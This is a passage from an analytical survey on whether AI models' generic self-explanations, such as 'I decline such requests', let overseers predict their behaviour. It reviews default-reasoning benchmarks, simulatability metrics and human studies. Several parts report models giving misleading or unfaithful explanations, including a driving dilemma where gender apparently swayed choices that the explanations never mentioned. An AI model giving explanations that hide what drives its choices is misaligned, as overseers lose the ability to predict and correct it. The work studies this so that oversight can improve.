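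Whether to accept a prediction also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model, asked twice why it declined a request, gives two incompatible reasons, both of which imply that it will decline the next one. The philosopher John Horty discusses such conclusions, which follow from each of two conflicting arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we can accept them when drawing a conclusion is valuable and errors do little harm, but should avoid them "when the cost of error rises". An overseer might therefore accept the prediction when estimating next week's refusals, but run more tests before relying on it to approve a release.

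### How language models handle default inferences

Since a second model can act as the overseer, it matters whether models draw default inferences and withdraw them at the right times. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Tweety and Nixon examples. They wrote 20 questions for each pattern, such as whether we can reasonably infer "David has a tail" from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". The models answered yes or no, and the researchers scored the answers against the judgments of experts in logic.

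On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus scored 97 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96 percent, and an early GPT-4 scored 94 percent. Seven models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and three scored far below it. Scores on questions about real kinds closely tracked scores on versions with invented kinds, such as "zarpies", so the models were probably responding to the form of the argument and not just recalling facts about animals.

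The models were much worse at separating default inference from entailment. For eight patterns, the researchers also asked whether the conclusion "deductively" follows, once with the generic premise and once with "all" added. For four of these patterns, the table shows the average share of "yes" answers, calculated from the published accuracies. The correct answer is yes in the first column of numbers, no in the second and yes in the third.

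| Argument | Reasonable to infer, from the generic | Follows deductively, from the generic | Follows deductively, from "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Adults have driving licenses; Mary has none; so Mary isn't an adult | 80% | 66% | 69% |
| The Tweety argument, adding that Tweety is a sparrow | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| The Tweety argument, adding that whales swim | 73% | 70% | 65% |

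Adding "all" made almost no difference. (In the other four patterns, "all" would conflict with another premise, such as "Tweety doesn't fly", so "no" is an understandable answer.) The models may have treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or they may have ignored the word "deductively" and answered whether the conclusion was reasonable. Either would produce the same table. Kirkpatrick and Sterken leave both possibilities open.

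When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, models sometimes made the first mistake in their written reasoning by treating an exception as a counterexample to the generic. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 percent, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. Three older open models, Yi 34B and two versions of Llama 2, account for more than half of that drop, and the other 15 fell by about 6 points on average. One version of GPT-4o improved by 17 points.

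These models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble when a conclusion needs to change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and several versions of Gemma 4, on 900 generated conversations. Each conversation sets out general rules about things with made-up names, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to say whether a conclusion now holds, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In the part on default rules, it also has to say whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

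GPT-5.1 judged the conclusion correctly 64 percent of the time in the easier conversations about default rules and 55 percent in the harder ones. It scored 71 to 97 percent when tracking which properties pass from a category to its subcategories. Reasoning before answering seems to help here, though it didn't help most of the older models. Qwen3-32B averaged 71 percent without reasoning first and ranked among the top three models with it.

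Sadhu and colleagues found that, after answering "yes", nearly all the models were less accurate when the next fact defeated the conclusion than when it supported it. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but did not change their answer. If these models handled explanations the same way, a model given the explanation "I decline such requests" might identify a new case as unusual and still predict a refusal.

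Earlier models had the opposite problem and changed their answers too easily. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) studied seven open models, now long outdated. The prompt showed a model agreeing that a generic such as "birds fly" is true, then added another sentence and asked again whether the generic was true. Some generics were everyday ones that the model had already accepted, and others were abstract, such as "birds have property P".

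Ideally, agreement would have stayed at 100 percent after a supporting example such as "owls fly" or an irrelevant sentence such as "lions have manes". Irrelevant sentences reduced it to below 50 percent for four of the seven models on everyday generics, and to below 20 percent for five on abstract ones. Even a supporting example cut Mixtral's agreement with abstract generics to under 10 percent. The larger models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested a year later mostly ignored irrelevant facts, so this weakness has at least diminished.

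Agreement also fell in all seven models after an exception such as "penguins don't fly", and on the abstract generics it dropped to zero in four of them. People who learn about penguins give up the conclusion that a particular penguin flies but still accept "birds fly". The models' response therefore looks more like the reverse of human non-monotonic reasoning, though Leidinger and colleagues describe the two as consistent. By the paper's own account, a classical reasoner would reject the generic. The abstract cases are harder to judge, because someone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has little reason to believe that birds have it.

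Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how strongly models extend a generic to an ordinary new case, which none of these experiments did. They repeated the 2002 experiment on "all bears", "bears" and "some bears" with models that process both images and text. They first tested whether ten models could recognize the pictured objects and understand "all" and "some". Many failed the second test. When told that 20 blocks were on a table and that 20 of them were red, several tended to deny that all the blocks were red. Only two models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, passed both tests.

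These two models then answered questions such as "Given that bears have the T9 hormone, does this bear have the T9 hormone?" The researchers used 100 categories, half of them animate, and ten invented properties to make 12,000 text questions and 60,000 questions with images. Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears", as people do. The generic form had less effect for inanimate categories than for animals.

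So at least these two models respond to the difference between "bears" and "all bears", though a yes-or-no test could miss it if "yes" were the more likely answer with both wordings. The bears in this experiment showed no sign of being unusual, which is when a default inference is most reasonable. We can't tell from these results whether the same models would withdraw the inference for a bear that was an exception.

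## Measuring whether an explanation predicts the model

Suppose a model explains an answer by saying that birds can fly, and a reader uses this to predict the model's answers about ten other birds. A researcher can ask the model about those birds and count the reader's correct predictions. Several groups have based measures of explanations on this idea, but they differ in which new questions they ask, what they let readers infer and what they compare the result with. These choices affect a generic explanation's score.

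### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures, which both start from one explanation and a set of counterfactual questions. The researchers first discard any question that the explanation gives no basis for answering. Simulation precision is the share of the remaining questions for which the reader predicts the model's answer correctly:

Precision = correct predictions / questions that allow a prediction

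Suppose the ten questions ask whether eagles, sparrows, pigeons, owls, gulls, ducks, swallows, parrots, penguins and ostriches can fly. The model answers yes for all but penguins and ostriches. A reader who takes "birds can fly" to cover every bird predicts ten yeses, eight of them correctly, so precision is 80 percent.

Simulation generality measures how varied the remaining questions are:

Generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

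Chen and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. The simplest divides the number of words that two questions share by the total number of distinct words in the two questions, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can eagles fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair in the bird example has this similarity, so the generality is 2/3.

Generality does not measure scope. If the reader made no predictions about penguins or ostriches, the explanation would cover two fewer birds, but its generality would still be 2/3.

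### What the first study found

The models in this 2023 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. They answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and explained their answers. The same two models then wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and human annotators predicted the models' answers.

One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where "pork is not commonly consumed". A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

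Precision on StrategyQA ranged from 77 percent for GPT-3.5 to 84 percent for GPT-4's post-hoc explanations. On a second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post, precision ranged from 85 to 93 percent. Chain-of-thought explanations had no clear advantage over post-hoc ones on either task.

Annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Plausibility was almost uncorrelated with precision (+0.012 on average). Different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at +0.39, so they were not rating at random. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to give explanations people like may not help people predict the models' behavior better.

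This conclusion is less secure because noise in the precision scores could hide a modest correlation. Only about 59 percent of the follow-up questions allowed a prediction, which leaves about six per explanation. If an explanation's true precision is 80 percent, a score based on six questions will typically be off by about 16 points by chance.

Precision was also unrelated to generality, with correlations between −0.01 and +0.05. We might expect a negative correlation if broad generics misled readers more than narrow ones, but this is a weak test because generality measures how varied the questions are, not how broadly readers apply a statement.

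### Reading generics as universal statements

Annotators often disagreed about what they could infer. In one case, a model said that a monkey would not outlive a human, and gave the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought they could now predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

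To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation entails it. Annotators could use common knowledge to fill gaps, but they had to treat the model's claims as true even when they were false. In the paper's example, a model's explanation includes the claim that "omnivores can use chopsticks". Pigs are omnivores, so the annotator must predict the answer that pigs can use chopsticks.

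But "omnivores can use chopsticks" is a generic, so it entails nothing about pigs. The conclusion follows only from "all omnivores can use chopsticks". The rule therefore makes annotators read generics as universal statements.

With pigs, this makes little difference. The model had used the same premise to conclude that Asian black bears can use chopsticks, and a pig is no more obvious an exception than a bear. A default inference gives the same prediction. The reading matters more when people can recognize an exception, as with the ten birds:

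| How the reader takes "birds can fly" | Prediction for penguins and ostriches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| It covers every bird | Yes | 8/10 = 80% |
| It has exceptions, including these two | No | 10/10 = 100% |
| It supports no prediction about unusual birds | None | 8/8 = 100% |

The model, its answers and its explanation are the same in all three rows. Chen and colleagues' rule requires the first reading, so their scores partly reflect a choice about how to read generics.

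It isn't clear how much this lowered the published scores. A precision of 80 percent means 20 wrong predictions out of 100. If half of those involved exceptions that a more careful reader would not have made predictions about, precision would rise to 80/90, or 89 percent. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers asked for follow-up questions whose answers a reader could guess with confidence, which favors typical cases over exceptions like penguins.

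In the error about Casablanca, GPT-4 seems not to have applied its stated reason the second time. The error doesn't look like a problem of scope, because bacon often comes from pork belly, and it is hard to see how pork belly could be an exception to a generalization that covers bacon.

### How much an explanation adds

The precision scores have no baseline to compare them with. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered about 76 percent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, and their explanations had an average precision of 80 percent. If the models were equally accurate on the follow-up questions, a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers would have predicted the models correctly about 76 percent of the time.

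Other researchers therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. An early example, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 predict how likely two small models were to answer "yes" to questions about topics such as power-seeking and sycophancy. For each prediction, GPT-4 saw the model's answers to ten similar questions. Adding the model's explanations of those answers did not improve the predictions on average.

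Mayne and colleagues reported better results with 18 newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, mostly descriptions of people. In one, a model reads a profile of an employee, predicts whether the employee will soon leave the company, and explains why. Five other models then predict the first model's answer for a second employee who differs in at most two features. They always see the answer for the first employee, and they predict once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset.

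The simulatability gain is the rise in the predictors' accuracy when they see the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest rise that was possible:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50 to 82.05 percent. They removed 9.55 of the 27.50 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of about 35 percent. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

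A higher gain doesn't mean that a model is easier to predict. With explanations, the predictors were right 81.4 percent of the time about Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.2 percent of the time about Gemma 3 4B. Claude's normalized gain was lower, at 28 percent, because the predictors were already more accurate about it without explanations. The gain also depends on what else the predictor sees. In *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 saw ten earlier answers. Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only one, so an explanation could add more.

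The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on these dilemmas was −30 percent, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also found low gains, between 1 and 10 percent, when three newer models explained their answers to questions designed to reveal social bias.

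A low gain can mean that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor didn't use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on predicting the outputs of text classifiers, including many of the classifiers' mistakes. Explanations changed the predictions only slightly. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70 percent of the time when they were given only the task and the names of the categories. The predictors seem to have relied mainly on their own classifications, so their scores are weak evidence about how anyone reads an explanation.

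### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, and in 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. The term is a little too strong, because the count can include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

One example comes from a dataset based on the 1994 US census. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and called her occupation the dominant factor. It then predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job earned less. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status. It said that such jobs "typically" paid more than $50,000, so the second prediction doesn't contradict it, but readers couldn't tell from it which executives would be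 exceptions.

In the census data, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age generally did not. Mayne and colleagues infer that misleading explanations mostly reflect models' difficulty in describing how they use the most relevant features, not hidden social bias.

### Expecting the same answer too often

Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer when it didn't. Without explanations, predictors made this mistake in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they made it in 12 to 20 percent. Explanations therefore led predictors to expect more uniform behavior, which was correct in these cases.

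The concern about generics is that readers will make the opposite mistake and expect the same answer when the model changes it. The published figures allow a partial check. When Qwen3-32B was the predictor, explanations reduced false predictions of change by 18.4 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 11.9 points. If the models kept their answers in more than 65 percent of the pairs, the reduction in false predictions of change would by itself have raised accuracy by more than 11.9 points (0.65 × 18.4 is about 12). In that case, explanations must also have made this predictor miss more of the real changes.

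The tables with these figures don't give the share of pairs in which the answer stayed the same, so we can't tell whether this happened. It could have happened even if the overall gain was positive. An overseer who mainly wants to know when a model will depart from its usual behavior could be worse off with the explanation, even if it improves predictions on average.

### Whether a model explains itself better than others do

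Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. To test whether a model's own explanations help more, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models.

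In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 said the strongest reason was that she had been there less than two years, while Claude emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job. The researchers then described an employee with more education who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

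Most cases were less clear. Another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 percent of the gain, depending on the family. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' reports about themselves mostly describe AI models in general.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that outsiders cannot get from its answers. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behavior, and each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. The two results are compatible because the outside models had different information. Those in Mayne and colleagues' test explained their own answers, which matched the other model's, without having seen any of the other model's answers. The outside model in Karvonen and colleagues'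 test had trained on many examples of the other model's behavior. In an online summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that models may just have learned facts about themselves during training. An outsider with enough data might learn the same facts.

### Choosing the new cases

Chen and colleagues used counterfactual questions written by language models. Mayne and colleagues object that such questions can be irrelevant or unrealistic, and that they can test what a model knows instead of whether it applies its stated reason.

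The example they criticize comes from Chen and colleagues' instructions for writing questions. In a model's explanation, a bee hummingbird weighs about two grams and a pea about one gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with a pea on it. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the answer, a reader has to know the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't give.

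Taking both cases from a real dataset mostly avoids this problem and also rules out impossible combinations of features. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Cases that differ in at most two features are very similar, which is a drawback because people value general statements for carrying over to less similar cases. Readers are also more likely to misjudge whether a statement applies to those cases. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed larger differences, up to five features. The main results therefore come from the cases where explanations help most. Hong and Roth likewise found that the benefit of explanations on StrategyQA depended strongly on how they changed the questions.

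### Random variation in answers

Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how many by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. They then calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always chose the model's most common answer to each question.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
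| Measured normalized gain | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible normalized gain | 77.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 46% | 38% |

Random variation therefore accounts for some of the errors but not most of them.

Variation between runs is a bigger problem for judging a single explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that one run should not count as definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful, because the model's answer and explanation can both change. Removing a comma from a prompt can also change the answer.

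Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Comparing one response to each version would have given much weaker evidence that the names mattered.

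Rates are especially important for habitual statements, which can be true of a model that sometimes behaves differently. Suppose a model declines 80 percent of a certain type of request, apparently at random, and outputs the statement "I decline such requests". A reader should predict a refusal each time, and will be wrong for about one request in five through no fault of the statement or the reader's choice. The reader would be mistaken only in expecting nearly every request to be refused, and a test with one yes-or-no prediction per request can't detect that mistake.

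### Open-ended tasks

Nobody can predict the exact words of a model's summary or advice. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into separate points and checks how many the model follows in a new case. If an explanation says that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, and the next summary includes only the event, the explanation's precision is 50 percent.

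In the human evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81 to 89 percent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 percent for medical suggestions. The explanations of summaries were also more general. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at describing skills, such as summarizing, than at describing how they use knowledge.

The instructions may account for part of the difference. For summaries, the researchers told the model to keep its explanations abstract and not to reveal the topic. A vague general statement can score well because it rules out very little. For example, almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The study didn't measure predictions without explanations, so it's unclear how much of the high precision came from predictions this easy.

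The medical results have their own problems. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 percent of the medical explanations into points correctly, compared with 96 percent of the explanations of summaries. The researchers could use only 52 of the 90 new medical questions, because the others lacked details that the explanation relied on.

Medical advice can also change when a patient adds a detail. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise, and a model that suggests exercising less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might suggest stopping the supplement instead. Every detail that supported the first suggestion is still there, so the method predicts the same suggestion and counts the new one as a failure. A reader making a default inference would withdraw the prediction on learning about the supplement.

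### The driving dilemma

In the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 stayed on course when that meant four men would die. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. Neither model's explanation mentioned gender.

The paper's main text attributes the phrase "the principle of not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts it appears in Claude's explanation. GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping the current course is "generally preferred over swerving". This wording explicitly allows exceptions, so choosing to swerve in the second version doesn't contradict it. Claude wrote that its principle "should take precedence", which is harder to reconcile with swerving in the second version.

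All five predictors wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to stay on course again. Its explanation may have been false, they may have read it too broadly, or its choice may have been due to chance. In each version, four people would die whichever option it chose, and it answered each version only once. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, it wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily".

Asking each version 30 times would help rule out chance. If GPT-5.2 consistently saved the women, gender would clearly matter. Researchers would then need other dilemmas to test whether it also generally prefers to stay on course. If it stayed on course in most dilemmas where gender was not a factor, its statement would be a usable generic with an important exception. If it swerved about half the time, the statement would be false.

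Precision and normalized gain measure only whether predictions were right, so they can't show whether an error came from an explanation's generic wording. To find out, researchers would have to change the wording and keep everything else the same. They could give some readers "birds can fly", others "all birds can fly" and others "most birds can fly", and ask all of them to predict the same model's answers about the same ten birds. Hong and Roth swapped "all" and "some" in the questions, not in the explanations. Chen and colleagues' rule would hide any difference between "birds can fly" and "all birds can fly", because annotators following it would read both as covering every bird.

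## Whether overseers misread the scope of explanations

If an overseer reads "I decline such requests" and wrongly predicts a refusal, that one error can't show that the overseer misread the statement, which may be false or have exceptions. Two findings together would show that overseers systematically misread scope:

- Across many statements, overseers expect the stated behavior in a larger share of cases than the model shows it.
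- This error shrinks when overseers read the same content with a quantity or an exception, such as "I decline about 80 percent of such requests" or "I decline such requests unless the user is a nurse".

To test for the first finding, researchers have to ask readers how often the behavior will occur, because single yes-or-no predictions can't reveal an overestimate.

Both findings also need a comparison with readers who see no explanation. Some people may expect software to behave the same way every time, regardless of how it explains itself. Reading "about 80 percent" would correct their estimates too, so better estimates with that wording would not prove that the generic statement had misled them.

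No existing study meets all these requirements, but several provide part of the evidence.

### Explanations of a single decision

People often extend an explanation to cases it doesn't cover. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were charts about one applicant, Alex. One type showed how Alex's score would change if a single feature, such as his rate of on-time payments, went up or down. The curve might look different for someone else, but all nine participants assumed the same trends applied to other applicants.

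The interviewers partly encouraged this by asking participants to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's charts. Their online study of 316 people is better evidence because participants could answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of the ten test questions.

Before the test, one group of participants studied the charts with only a brief note about what the charts showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a chart couldn't be used to answer their question and why. A third group had a version of the chatbot that also gave them a chart that could. No group had a chatbot during the test.

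| Type of chart | Correct with charts only | Correct after a chatbot stated the limits | Correct after it also supplied another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each feature contributed to the score | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| How the score changes as one feature changes | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Stating the limits of an explanation therefore reduced errors, as the test for misreading requires. Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would score 60 percent, so part of the improvement could come from a general increase in caution. Caution alone can't explain the result for the group that also received another chart, because that group scored well above 60 percent.

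The charts contained no generics, though. A chart about Alex gives no information about other applicants, so someone who applies it to another applicant has gone outside its scope. The generic "I decline such requests" is explicitly about many cases, and a reader may know which cases those are but still underestimate how many of them are exceptions.

Earlier research found similar problems. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied 147 people without technical training who used explanations of individual loan decisions to form a picture of the whole model. Their confidence in their understanding fell after the researchers tested it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people inferred whether a feature had counted for or against a decision when the explanation didn't include that information. It concludes that checking whether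 people understand what an explanation states is not enough. A test of generics likewise has to ask readers about the exceptions the statement leaves out.

### Predictions with and without an explanation

In January 2026, Hong and Roth published the study that comes closest to testing how people use a language model's general reasons. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and made seven changed versions of each. 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first from its original answer alone and later from that answer and its explanation.

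| How the question changed | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Word of degree swapped, such as "all" for "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
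| All versions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations helped slightly on average, adding about 14 correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could be chance, but the results would be hard to reconcile with a large harmful effect on average, which counts against a simple claim that explanations mislead people. As with Mayne and colleagues' results, an average gain could still hide a loss on the cases where GPT-4 departed from its stated reason.

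Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. We would expect this if they treated a general reason as settling new cases. However, everyone saw the version with explanations after already thinking about the same questions, and this familiarity may have made them more confident.

The condition that swaps "all" for "some" changes only the question, not the explanation, so it can't show whether "birds fly" misleads readers more than "most birds fly". The condition also includes changes to other words of degree, such as "must" to "should" and "excellent" to "good".

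Even without explanations, participants were right 82 percent of the time. In the full set of these questions, the models changed their answers about 40 percent of the time. If that rate also held for the 50 items in the human study, someone who always predicted that the answer would stay the same would have been right about 60 percent of the time. Participants did better than that, so they probably noticed that changing the quantity could change the answer. They may be less alert to quantity when a reason contains no quantity word.

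Hong and Roth do not report whether people's errors leaned toward expecting the same answer. Even if they did, the instructions could have contributed, because they listed "same conditions" leading to the "same answer" as a typical way to reason. (They also listed the opposite pattern, for questions that reverse a condition.)

Participants' comments show that they read the scope of explanations differently. One noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Another noticed that GPT-4's reason applied only "if all conditions align", saw that the new question changed a condition, and was unsure what GPT-4 would answer.

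### Language models as judges

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. These judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1, but mostly because the judges declined less often.

For example, GPT-4.1 used GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations to predict answers to the questions with swapped words of degree. With the explanations, it attempted 66 percent of these questions instead of 39 percent, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84 to 85 percent. If its earlier predictions stayed the same, about 87 percent of the added ones were correct. The explanations led GPT-4.1 to generalize more often, and in this case it usually did so correctly.

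The researchers also measured anchoring, the judges' tendency to predict that a model will repeat its original answer. When the judges saw GPT-4's explanations, anchoring fell in 26 of 28 comparisons, by as much as 24 percentage points. The drop reached 30 points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong. On this evidence, explanations made the judges expect less uniform behavior.

Mayne and colleagues found the reverse. Explanations made their predictors less likely to expect a change that didn't happen. The results may differ because these predictors had to answer every time, whereas Hong and Roth's judges attempted more questions once they had the explanation, and a change may have seemed likely in the added questions. Hong and Roth's paper also gives only the change in anchoring, so we can't compare how often the judges expected a repeated answer with how often GPT-4 repeated one.

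Hong and Roth measured anchoring only in model judges, so their results may not apply to people. The judges and the human participants made the same prediction on only about 60 percent of the questions, compared with about 50 percent expected from random guessing. An overseer who tests explanations on model judges alone could therefore miss mistakes that people would make.

### Expecting consistency without an explanation

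People also generalize from one answer to another when a model gives no reasons. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates.

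For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly, so the researchers had to search for pairs where it would. But when people did generalize, they could be too confident. After Llama 2 70B correctly tracked players who traded positions in a soccer match, people raised their estimates for a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong.

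Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce these judgments and used it to score eight language models, all now outdated. The score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when both counted equally, but lowest (0.379) when doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as it might for a very cautious user. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

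The models' scores differed little, however. With that weighting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it about a 62 percent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. The figure is about 61 percent for Alpaca, a much weaker model and the best scorer under this weighting. People would have been overconfident about all eight models.

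These estimates are about whether models answer correctly, not whether they follow a habit such as declining requests. But they show that people can expect too much consistency without reading any general statement. If someone overestimates how often a model declines requests, the statement "I decline such requests" may have misled them, or they may have expected consistent refusals after seeing one.

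### When explaining hides exceptions

Overseers sometimes have to write explanations as well as read them. An auditor may read a dozen transcripts, write down why the model refused in each, and then predict what it will do next. Two experiments from 2013 suggest that explaining each case can make exceptions harder to learn.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn which of ten invented vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". People could memorize each vehicle's color, which was unique, or they could notice that Daxes were generally suited to cold climates and Kezes to warm ones. For half the participants this pattern always held, and for the others two of the ten vehicles broke it.

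Some participants had to explain aloud why each vehicle might belong to its category, while the others said whatever they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of those who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25 percent of the others. When the pattern was reliable, explaining did no harm and may have helped a little.

In the second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, with age and personality as imperfect guides. Participants who explained each individual's behavior made more mistakes about the exceptions than those who expected to explain it later. The difference remained in the fifth and final round, even though participants had received the correct answer after every guess.

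Williams and colleagues think that asking "why?" makes people look for broad patterns and neglect details about individual cases. Their participants came up with their own explanations, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone reads a model's explanation. But the experiments identify a cause of overgeneralization that better wording wouldn't remove. An auditor could see every exception in a model's record and still overlook them while looking for a reason that covers the other cases.

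Hong and Roth required participants to justify every prediction, both with and without GPT-4's explanation. This requirement may have encouraged people to overgeneralize in both conditions, but it can't easily explain the difference between them.

### How broadly people and models read generics

*Generics in science communication* is the most direct comparison of how people and language models read generics. It covers 432 people, including 192 who counted as laypeople because they had at most an undergraduate degree, and 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

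The researchers selected 18 findings from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each participant saw six as generics, six in the past tense ("reduced") and six with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated how broadly each finding applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

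Across all groups, ratings were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for generics, and 0.30 points lower for hedged findings. The wording therefore changed how broadly readers took a finding to apply by about a third of a step on the scale. The groups differed from one another by more than that. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how far each group's ratings were from those of laypeople who read the same wording.

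| Group | Generic | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.60 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.55 |

Both models read generics more broadly than laypeople did, and laypeople read them more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. DeepSeek's ratings were about one point higher than the biomedical researchers' ratings, and about a point and a half higher for findings in the past tense.

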